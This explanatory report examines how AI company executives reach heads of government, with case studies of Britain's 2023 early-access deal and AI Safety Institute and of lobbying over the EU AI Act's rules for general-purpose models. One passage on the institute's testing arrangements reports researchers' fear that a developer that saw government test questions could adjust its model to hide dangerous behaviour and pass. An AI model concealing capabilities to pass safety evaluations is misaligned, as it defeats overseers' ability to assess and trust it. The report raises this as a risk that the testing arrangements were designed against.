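# AI companies' access to heads of government and its effect on national AI policy

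## How AI companies reach heads of government, and how influence can be shown

Since 2023 the chief executives of AI companies have often met presidents and prime ministers, in private and at international summits. Most of these executives lead frontier AI developers, the firms that build the most capable general AI models. The best known of these firms are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Other executives lead companies such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that the models run on. Over the same period governments have had to decide how strictly to regulate AI, which countries may buy advanced chips, and where to allow large data centres. The companies have money at stake in all of these decisions. It is hard to show whether their talks with a head of government (the person who leads a country's executive, such as a prime minister or the US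 president) change the outcome, because much of the evidence is not public.

### The channels

A company can put its case to a government in several ways, some of which never bring its chief executive into the leader's office.

- A private meeting gives an executive the leader's attention with few other people in the room. Kitson (2026), in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*, reported that US President Donald Trump had dinner with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on 27 September 2026.
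- A telephone call does the same work at short notice. In December 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, used one to stress safe development to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026).
- A seat at a summit puts an executive in front of several leaders at once. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all due at the June 2026 meeting in France of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, as Constantin (2026), in *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit*, reported beforehand.
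- A signed memorandum sets down what a government and a company intend to do together, usually without legal force. Britain signed one with OpenAI in July 2025.
- An adviser with industry ties brings the industry's view of a problem into government without any meeting. Canada has a scheme for placing fifty outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields in its public service, which von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, describes.
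- A former official whom a company hires knows who decides and what persuades them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, recall a US telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left for a senior post at Comcast, a company the agency regulated.
- A formal consultation response is a written comment on a policy that the government has not yet settled. Anyone may send one. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American AI proposals and requests for information.

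The movement of people in both directions between government and industry is called the "revolving door", and research on it is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, presumably because toughness showed competence. The same brief also includes evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs grew friendlier to industry in their last year in office. A job move alone is therefore weak evidence about an official's earlier decisions.

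### Why both sides want to meet

Governments lack knowledge of the newest models because the people who understand them mostly work for the firms that build them. Von Knebel notes that regulators cannot match those firms' research budgets or salaries. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that an agency may lack specialists, and that even one with good specialists would not know how users behave, how engineers adjust a system once it is in service, or how a firm weighs one risk against another, because that knowledge comes from running the product. Dickinson opposes most new technology law and so has a reason to stress what lawmakers cannot know, but von Knebel, who wants stronger regulators, describes much the same shortage.

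Only the developer has a new model before launch, so a government that wants pre-release access, in which one of its own bodies tests the model before the public can use it, must either pass a law that compels the company or ask for its consent. A chief executive can give that consent in one conversation.

Heads of government may also court AI companies to attract investment. When Canada held the G7 presidency, then prime minister Justin Trudeau met Amodei and four other technology executives, including the heads of the chip firms AMD and Arm. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's published account, Trudeau presented the country as an ideal partner for AI and pointed to its minerals, clean energy and research institutes.

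In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler listed four things that an industry may seek from the state: direct subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or encourage complementary products, and price-fixing. Stigler was writing about industries such as airlines, oil refining and trucking. Price-fixing has no obvious counterpart in the AI cases, but the other three apply fairly well. Airlines lobbied for federal spending on airports, and AI companies similarly need power stations, grid connections and data centres. At a White House roundtable on AI infrastructure in September 2024, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia, and no academics or civil society groups attended, according to the Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories*.

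Public money reaches AI companies mainly through contracts. A company may want fewer rules because compliance is expensive, or it may welcome rules that it already meets but smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Dickinson warns that large firms offer their own internal practices to lawmakers as "best practices" and so turn them into a barrier for others.

Companies also gain standing, which is hard to measure but may make the next meeting easier for an executive to get. The Oxford Political Review essay, a critical opinion piece, argues that governments treat chief executives as impartial experts even though they are selling a product. Its best example is a May 2023 US Senate hearing at which Senator John Kennedy asked Altman to tell the senators what rules to write.

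### Access, influence and capture

Access is the chance to put a case directly to a decision-maker, whatever the outcome. It is the easiest of the three to observe, because one only has to establish whether a meeting took place. Amodei had access at the highest level when he dined with Trump. Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development* (2026) reported that Amodei had called for slower development of AI and for independent evaluation of it. Kitson reported that Trump still opposed a slowdown after the dinner, arguing that strict rules might let China overtake the United States.

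A company has influence when a government makes a decision it would not have made without the company's effort. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, adopts the political scientist Jack Nagel's definition of influence as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. This definition is slightly wider because it includes cases where the actor did nothing. Dür's example is European farm policy, where officials are likely to anticipate the anger of farm lobbies before they draft a reform, so the lobbies get their way without having to lobby. Something similar could happen with AI if a government softened a bill for fear that a company would build its data centres elsewhere. Social scientists call this structural power, and there is no meeting to find as evidence of it.

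Regulatory capture is a more serious charge. The idea goes back to Stigler, who argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though later writers have tied it to his name. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the theory and evidence since then. It defines capture broadly as the process through which special interests affect state intervention of any kind, and narrowly as the process through which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should control them. Dickinson quotes both definitions.

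Neither sense of "capture" suits the AI cases well. The broad sense would cover almost any successful lobbying, including a charity's, so it does not distinguish capture from influence. The narrow sense fits a power company with its own regulator, but several AI companies compete with one another, and a president or prime minister, rather than an agency, makes many of the decisions.

Carpenter and Moss offer a definition between the two. Capture occurs when an industry intends and acts to turn regulation away from the public interest and toward its own, and does so consistently or repeatedly. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore state what the public interest was, in a form that others could dispute and disprove, and show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest. They must also show that the industry meant to cause the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly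 caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, because a rule that serves the public may also suit a company. A single favourable decision is not enough either, because the definition requires a pattern. The two editors admit that such a strict standard may miss some real cases, but they accept that risk because they think false alarms are far more common.

Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, puts this in simple algebra. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, and *C* the loss that capture causes. The regulation is worth having if *B* − *K* reaches some minimum, which for simplicity can be zero. Capture is weak if *B* − *K* − *C* stays above that minimum, because the public gets less than it should but still more than it would with no regulation. Capture is strong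 if *B* − *K* − *C* falls below the minimum, and the public would then do better to scrap the regulation or start again. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They also think that industries today more often press to weaken regulation than to expand it to keep out competitors, which was Stigler's main concern.

### Four questions to ask of a policy change

According to Dür, influence is hard to measure mainly because groups use several channels at once, opposing groups push back, and pressure may come early, when officials set the agenda, or late, when they carry out a decision. Four questions address most of these difficulties.

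1. What was the policy before? The answer has to reach back beyond the meeting to the first drafts and promises, because a company that shaped the first draft has no need to lobby later.
2. What did the company ask for? A public statement may be a bargaining position, and a company may care about one clause of a long bill and very little about the rest.
3. What changed, and how soon? A change within days of a talk is suggestive, but a government can seldom write a complex rule in days, so great speed may also mean that officials had the text ready.
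4. Who else wanted the same thing, or what else was happening? Other ministries, rival companies, voters, foreign governments and court rulings all belong here.

Accounts of lobbying most often skip the fourth. Moss and Carpenter give a case from 1927, when the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Historians long took this as a favour to existing stations, which gained from having fewer competitors. Two contributors to their book re-examined the record and found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper pressure. The stations had little need to, because every major group, from listeners to radio manufacturers, supported the decision.

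Suppose a country is planning a licence for powerful AI models, and its strictness can be scored from 0 (no rule) to 10 (very strict). In January the ministry in charge favours 8. In March the head of an AI company, who would like 2, talks privately with the prime minister. In April the government adopts 4. One measure of influence that Dür describes takes the distance between the company's preferred score and the starting score, then subtracts the distance between its preferred score and the final score. The result is 6 − 2 = 4, and a newspaper could fairly report that the company got most of what it wanted after one conversation.

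The score would still be 4 if the finance ministry had told the cabinet in February that a strict licence would cost too much to run, universities and small firms had also complained, and the cabinet was already settling on 4. But the company would have had no influence. The prime minister might even have invited the executive to have a supporter on the day of the announcement, in which case the decision would have caused the meeting.

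The score can also miss real influence. Suppose that after a serious accident the public demanded a 10, and the private talk kept the April rule at 8. The company would score zero because the rule did not change, even though the company had real influence. Carpenter and Moss compare careless claims of capture to convicting a son of his father's murder because neighbours had heard the two quarrelling a few days earlier. The quarrel is a good reason to investigate the son, but it is not enough to convict him.

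Tracing each step from request to decision tends to understate influence, Dür argues, because some steps happen in private and leave no documents to show that they took place. Comparing wishes with outcomes tends to overstate it. Dür recommends combining the two methods, as the four questions roughly do. A later project in which Dür took part compared the wishes of more than 1,000 interest groups with the outcomes of 70 European legislative proposals. It found that business had far less influence than people might assume, according to scilog's *The single market of interests*. This finding is a reason not to presume that a company got its way, but it is a weaker guide to talks with a head of government, which bypass the ordinary legislative process and involve far fewer people.

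### What read-outs leave out

For many of these talks, the only official source is a read-out, the short summary that a government publishes afterwards. In a typical one, from the Prime Minister of Canada, officials named the five executives and described at some length what Trudeau told them about Canada's strengths. They called the talks a chance for Trudeau "to hear directly from" leading companies, but did not report what he heard, what any company asked for, whether he agreed to anything, or what the staff on either side would do next.

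This gap is serious because it concerns the second of the four questions. Officials write read-outs to present their own leader well, and they have no duty to record a request that the leader refused or would rather not discuss. Lists of ministers' meetings, such as Britain's, add dates and a few words on each meeting's purpose. Some encounters produce no official summary, and the guests seldom describe them publicly. Open Magazine noted, for example, that Amodei declined to discuss the dinner with Trump.

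Read-outs are still useful because they establish the date of the talk, which is needed to answer the third question, and show what a government wanted the public to believe about it. The company's side has to come from other sources, such as its consultation responses, its public letters, leaked papers and later interviews. Interviews need particular care because lobbyists may exaggerate their success to impress the people who pay them, or play it down to avoid rousing opponents. Dür observes that politicians, by contrast, tend to insist that nobody influenced them.

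## Downing Street, May 2023: early access to models and the AI Safety Institute

On 24 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of three frontier AI developers at 10 Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Less than three weeks later Sunak announced that the three companies would let the British government examine their models early. Britain was the first country to reach such an agreement, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The government body that grew out of the agreement is still testing new models in 2026. The two accounts of the meeting, an official statement from the same day and a journalist's later reconstruction, differ on what the companies promised.

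### British policy before the meeting

Britain had already chosen light regulation. On 29 March 2023 the government published a white paper setting out its planned policy on AI. Ministers wanted to avoid "heavy-handed legislation", according to the UK Government's *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*. They would leave AI to existing regulators, such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Competition and Markets Authority, which would apply five broad principles in their own sectors. Inside Privacy's *UK Government adopts a pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* contrasted Britain, which planned no new AI law or regulator, with the European Union. The only legislation ministers mentioned was a possible later measure to make regulators consider the principles consistently.

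The government's press release on this plan quoted praise from the head of Microsoft UK and from Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer and a member of the UK AI Council. Ministers also said that businesses had "warmly welcomed" the first proposals in a consultation the year before. AI companies therefore had a say in the policy well before their chief executives met Sunak.

The government had also already committed money. On 24 April Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. (Foundation models are large systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that can do many different tasks.) The UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presents this mostly as industrial policy. The taskforce would build national capability, spend money on infrastructure and public-service procurement, and start its first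 pilots in public services within six months. Donelan also promised that it would prioritise making the systems safe and reliable.

In mid-May the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a former adviser to Downing Street, told *The Times* that ministers favoured a light touch even though civil servants had warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival. LBC reported his remarks in *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023), eleven days before the meeting.

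### The two accounts of 24 May

The official account of the meeting is the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement by Sunak and the three chief executives. Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, also attended. The group discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", along with voluntary steps the companies were considering and ways for countries to cooperate. Sunak defended the white paper's approach, and the executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce. The statement contains no promise of access to models and records no requests from the companies.

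According to an account TIME published twenty months later, the three executives and some of their advisers met Sunak and his officials in Downing Street. They first discussed the benefits of AI for the British economy, and then Sunak surprised the visitors by turning to the risks. He invited them to an international summit on AI safety, which he had not yet announced publicly. He also got each executive to agree to give the taskforce access to new models before their release.

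TIME's two unnamed sources recalled Sunak asking why the executives had signed a worrying declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war, but this does not fit the dates. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did sign a one-sentence statement that made this comparison about the risk of extinction from AI. However, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it on 30 May, six days after the meeting, as IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported at the time.

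The three may have signed in advance, and someone may have told Sunak. The organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so they presumably began collecting them before 30 May, but this does not show when these three signed. Alternatively, the sources may have attached a later document to an earlier conversation. Either way, the executives and Sunak did discuss existential threats on 24 May, because the official statement mentions them. A mistake about the document would matter mainly because TIME's account is also the only evidence that Sunak, rather than his guests, raised the risks.

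The official account of the meeting does not mention access, perhaps because Sunak and the executives agreed on the principle and left the wording to their staff. Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind. The read-out, the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023), contains no promise of access either, only an agreement to stay in touch about safe development.

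### What "early or priority access" meant

Sunak (2023) made the promise public on 12 June in *PM London Tech Week speech*, announcing that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety work. He said the purpose was to build better evaluations and to understand the systems' opportunities and risks. He also said that Britain would host the summit later that year.

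The phrase "early or priority access" was ambiguous. "Early" access suggests access before release. But a company could arguably give "priority" access to a model already released, by putting the government ahead of other researchers, and the word "or" would let it choose. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. Downing Street did not know either. TIME reported that officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and a small team was still trying to work out what the agreement meant.

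How much Britain could do with the models depended on whether it would receive their weights. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A company that hands over the weights in effect hands over the product, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the company's help, study its internal workings and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

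Officials asked for the models' weights. With the weights, the government could have examined a model more deeply than is possible by typing questions to it. It could also have run the model on its own secure computers and tested what the model knew about classified subjects such as nuclear secrets. If the companies kept the models on their own machines, they might be able to watch the tests.

The companies would not consider the request. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft by hostile states and others. If they gave the weights to one government, other governments, including undemocratic ones, could ask for the same. Relations grew strained. Officials then realized they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

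TIME describes the episode as an early lesson in who held power. Officials concluded that they had to stay on good terms with the companies, because a company they antagonised could end their access altogether. That reading is fair, but there was also a real technical reason for giving way, and the two are hard to separate. Giving way did limit what Britain could test. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME in 2025 that its tests could not rule out every risk, and that with the access it then had, some experiments were possible only inside the companies. He said the institute would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

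The two sides still had to settle whether the companies could watch the government's tests. Some researchers feared that a company that saw the test questions could adjust its model to hide dangerous behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests on their servers and not to make testers identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models.

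They worked around that limit with substitutes. Irving explained that a tester can ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. If the model can design advanced experiments or give detailed advice for the harmless virus, it can do the same for the dangerous one. The method works only if the two tasks need the same skills, and it cannot show directly whether a model has learned a particular secret.

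### The Bletchley Park summit and its critics

Sunak held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Delegates came from 27 governments, according to Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*. Altman and Elon Musk were among the executives who attended. On the first day, Britain published a declaration, signed by 28 countries and the European Union, that held the makers of powerful AI responsible for its safety but did not bind anyone to specific rules.

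On the second day Sunak announced that AI companies had agreed to give governments early access to their models for safety tests. Perrigo pointed out that Sunak had announced much the same thing in June and had not explained what was new. Sunak also turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. In the same week President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to notify the US government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share the results of safety tests, while Britain relied on companies' promises for similar information.

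Gill (2023), writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, judged in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that the summit's results were near the upper end of what anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. Gill was less impressed by Sunak's interview of Musk on Musk's own social network, calling it "oddly deferential". Sunak asked for Musk's predictions, did not challenge them, and sought his approval for the decision to invite China.

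On 30 October, before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter protesting against its guest list and agenda. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) summarises the letter. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress (the federation of British unions) and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American union federation also signed. The signatories objected that the government had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, while the companies that built the most advanced systems sought to shape the rules. They also argued that the agenda dwelt on remote risks to human existence and neglected present harms, such as an algorithm dismissing a worker or a lender profiling an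 applicant by postcode.

Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reported that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had already explained that the venue was small and only 100 people could come. That does not explain how the guests were chosen. Some civil-society groups attended the closed sessions. One of their delegates, Vidushi Marda of the non-profit REAL ML, told Perrigo that most of these groups came from Britain and the United States, and that the important decisions were "pretty opaque" even to people in the room. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group, went further and described "a complete industry capture of this conversation". But Kak also welcomed the late widening of the summit's scope to include nearer-term risks. Critics may have helped bring about that change, but the published accounts do not establish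 who was responsible.

### The institute's access in 2026

By January 2025, the AI Safety Institute had tested 16 models, according to TIME, including at least three frontier models before their launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It often did not publish its results or disclose whether the companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

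The institute's access has since grown. In 2026 the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, described agreements under which OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share frontier models with the institute before deployment. When Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, the institute was the only non-American body given access to judge its safety. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them. The CEPA author held a Google policy fellowship, and Google owns one of the four companies, so the article's warm tone calls for some caution. The article does acknowledge that the institute cannot impose decisions on anyone.

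In September 2026 this access briefly broke down. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico reported the request, citing a senior US official and another person familiar with the matter (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request also covered models the two companies had launched on 22 September. The US official explained that "they're American companies" and that Washington applied the same policy to every new frontier model.

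On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the US government had then reversed the request (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute can no longer take its access for granted. It has no legal power to make a company share a model, and only new legislation could give it that power. The institute shows no sign of wanting to set rules. Staff at the AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the *Telegraph* report, that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

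### Did the companies steer Britain, or did Sunak win something from them?

Critics of the summit suspected that the companies had drawn Britain towards a focus on extreme risks and away from binding law. The meeting can't have turned ministers against new legislation, because they had already rejected it in March. The companies may have influenced that decision through the consultation, or helped to keep it in place afterwards. Public concern about AI rose during 2023, and a government under pressure to legislate could point to the companies' promises instead. But neither account of the meeting mentions ministers dropping a bill they had been considering.

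The evidence for the first half is stronger. In April, before the meeting, the government had described the £100 million mainly as a way to build and spread AI. In June, after the meeting, Sunak cited the same sum as proof that Britain was dedicating more money to AI safety than any other government. The extinction statement, which more than 350 scientists, researchers and executives signed, also came between the two descriptions, and Sunak told his June audience that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of the most extreme risks. The executives' public campaign may well have influenced him more than anything they told him in private. Civil servants had also warned him of the existential threat before the meeting. In October he published the government's own analysis of the risks, with an assessment by the intelligence agencies. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (UK Government, 2023),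 he listed weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud and child abuse first, and described the extreme cases as the most unlikely.

The rival interpretation is that Sunak used the meeting to get something from the companies. The order of events supports this, since no agreement on early access to models existed anywhere before May, and by June three competitors had promised it. If TIME's sources are right, he also chose the subject. But the companies gave up little. They were already considering voluntary safety measures, and in July they made a broader set of voluntary commitments at the White House, which suggests that they were ready to promise something similar to any important government that asked. They also gained free testing by experts paid by British taxpayers.

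On this evidence, Sunak probably influenced the companies' decision to give the government access to their models, but the companies had more say over the form of that access. They kept the weights and the right to end access. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that it had little choice while the arrangement was voluntary. The clearest case of a company position changing what the British government did is the government's decision to drop its request for weights. It did so during negotiations in the weeks after Sunak's June announcement, which came after the meeting in the cabinet room.

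## Mistral, France and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models

Companies that wanted to change the EU's AI Act had to persuade several institutions, because nobody in the EU has as much authority over legislation as a British prime minister. In London, three chief executives could agree on access to their models with the prime minister alone. Critics most often name Mistral, a Paris start-up, as the company that succeeded in changing the Act. It was only months old when the negotiations over the Act reached their crisis in November 2023.

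The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals for EU laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where ministers of the 27 national governments sit, each settle on their own version. Negotiators from the three bodies then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and both Parliament and the Council must approve it. In the Council, a law like this one needs the support of at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four governments can block it if they represent more than 35%. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half the population, so they need only one ally to block a law. Ministers follow their government's line, so a company that wins over a president or chancellor can put the law at risk without persuading anyone in Brussels.

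### OpenAI's requests and Altman's tour

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by use. Software that screens job applicants, for example, would count as "high-risk", and its maker would have to meet strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. This scheme was a poor fit for general-purpose AI models, the EU's legal term for models that can do many tasks and go into many products, because their developers cannot know every use in advance.

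In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, three of its staff told Commission officials they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published the official record of that meeting and a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to the Commission and the Council in September. In the paper, the company argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions, and freedom to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment.

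OpenAI got much of what it asked for. The version that Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Instead, it gave developers of what Parliament then called "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, which included assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported this separate category and that officials had asked for its comments in 2022. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to keep the strictest duties off the makers of general-purpose systems, so the change cannot be credited to OpenAI alone. OpenAI made its requests through its staff and a written paper, not through a head of government.

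In May 2023, Altman met President Emmanuel Macron of France, Chancellor Olaf Scholz of Germany and the prime ministers of Spain and Britain on a tour whose announced stops did not include Brussels, Courthouse News reported. On 24 May, the day of the Downing Street meeting, he said that the draft Act "would be overregulating" but that he had heard it would "get pulled back", and that OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained", and two days later Altman said the company had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

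Daily Sabah (2023) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said Altman might be pressing individual countries but doubted this would change the law's direction. Parliament adopted its duties for foundation models three weeks later, so the tour had no visible effect there. Its effect on Paris and Berlin is harder to judge, because both governments publicly opposed those duties only in the autumn, after two domestic companies had been making a similar case for months.

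### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cédric O

The two companies were Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German start-up backed by the software firm SAP and the engineering firm Bosch. Much of what the public knows about their access comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that investigates lobbying in Brussels and opposed the outcome. Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after the company's founding in April 2023, when it had 22 employees. They also went to a dinner with Macron at the Élysée Palace. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, wrote afterwards that the highest level of the state had announced something based on what he had said the week before. The campaigners take this as a sign that the dinner changed France's position on the AI Act. Polu's remark suggests that Macron was listening, but Polu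 did not name the announcement, and he did not work for Mistral.

Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O. He had advised Macron on the digital economy from 2017 and served as digital minister from 2019 until May 2022. He was also a founding member of Macron's political movement, according to his biography at the Prairie Institute, a French AI research centre. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, and he advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites his move as an example of the revolving door.

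France's High Authority for Transparency in Public Life, which oversees the ethics of public officials, had forbidden O to lobby his former colleagues in government or to own shares in technology companies, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reported that the authority confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on him. This does not mean the authority found that he broke the rules. In the French Senate, Catherine Morin-Desailly said "we know" that O and Mistral had influenced the government's position to weaken the law, PYMNTS reported.

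O's critics also accuse him of changing his mind for money. As a minister in 2022, he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that made European rules differ from American ones. In 2023 he helped to launch an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Questioned under oath by a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026, he replied that his positions had not changed "one iota", according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). He said the provisions he opposed had entered the text in September 2023. The European Parliament had in fact voted for duties on foundation models in June, but that was still after he left office. He could consistently support more regulation in general and oppose these duties, but by 2023 he also had a financial reason to oppose them.

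Aleph Alpha had similar access in Germany. Between June and November 2023 it had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at a government retreat in August. In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate uses of AI models, not the models themselves.

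### The paper of November 2023

On 10 November 2023 the trilogue broke down. French and German officials wanted the planned rules for foundation models withdrawn, and Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, who advised a German member of the Parliament, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have put the law's chance of passing at "maybe 0% or 10%".

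Eight days later, Italy, France and Germany's joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications, so the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". For foundation models, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what a model is for, how it works, where it fails and how it did in tests for bias and security. A public body could check the cards. Governments would consider penalties only after an observation period, and only if developers repeatedly broke the code without correcting the breaches. The three also opposed a two-tier system with heavier duties for some models. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, called this a U-turn, and a parliament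 official told Euractiv (2023) that it was "a declaration of war".

Aleph Alpha had pressed the paper's central principle on German ministers, and it reached Brussels after months of meetings. That is better evidence of influence than anything from Altman's tour. But the principle was older than those meetings. The Commission had built its 2021 draft around uses, and Microsoft and Google had defended the same division of duties before Mistral existed. Italy also signed the paper, although neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha was Italian.

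The governments also had their own reasons. Fortune (2023) attributed their position to a wish to protect local companies, and in April 2023 officials in Habeck's ministry had recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much press. Ministers looking for a national champion will invite its founder to dinner whether or not the founder lobbies them. The companies probably supplied arguments and urgency to governments that already wanted to help them. The meetings may explain why France and Germany were ready to risk the whole law over this point, but no published document shows that a particular meeting changed either government's mind.

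### What the final text requires

In December 2023, after 36 hours of talks, the negotiators agreed on a two-tier system. The Act became law in 2024. Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, which suited Mistral because it had released some of its models this way.

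The second tier covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the text would raise the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not require the developer to seek authorisation, although O told the French inquiry that it did.

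| | What France, Germany and Italy wanted | What the Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Codes of conduct | Binding duties, with a voluntary code of practice as one way to show compliance |
| Tiers | One approach for all foundation models | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |
| Documentation | Model cards | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data |
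| Penalties | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026 |

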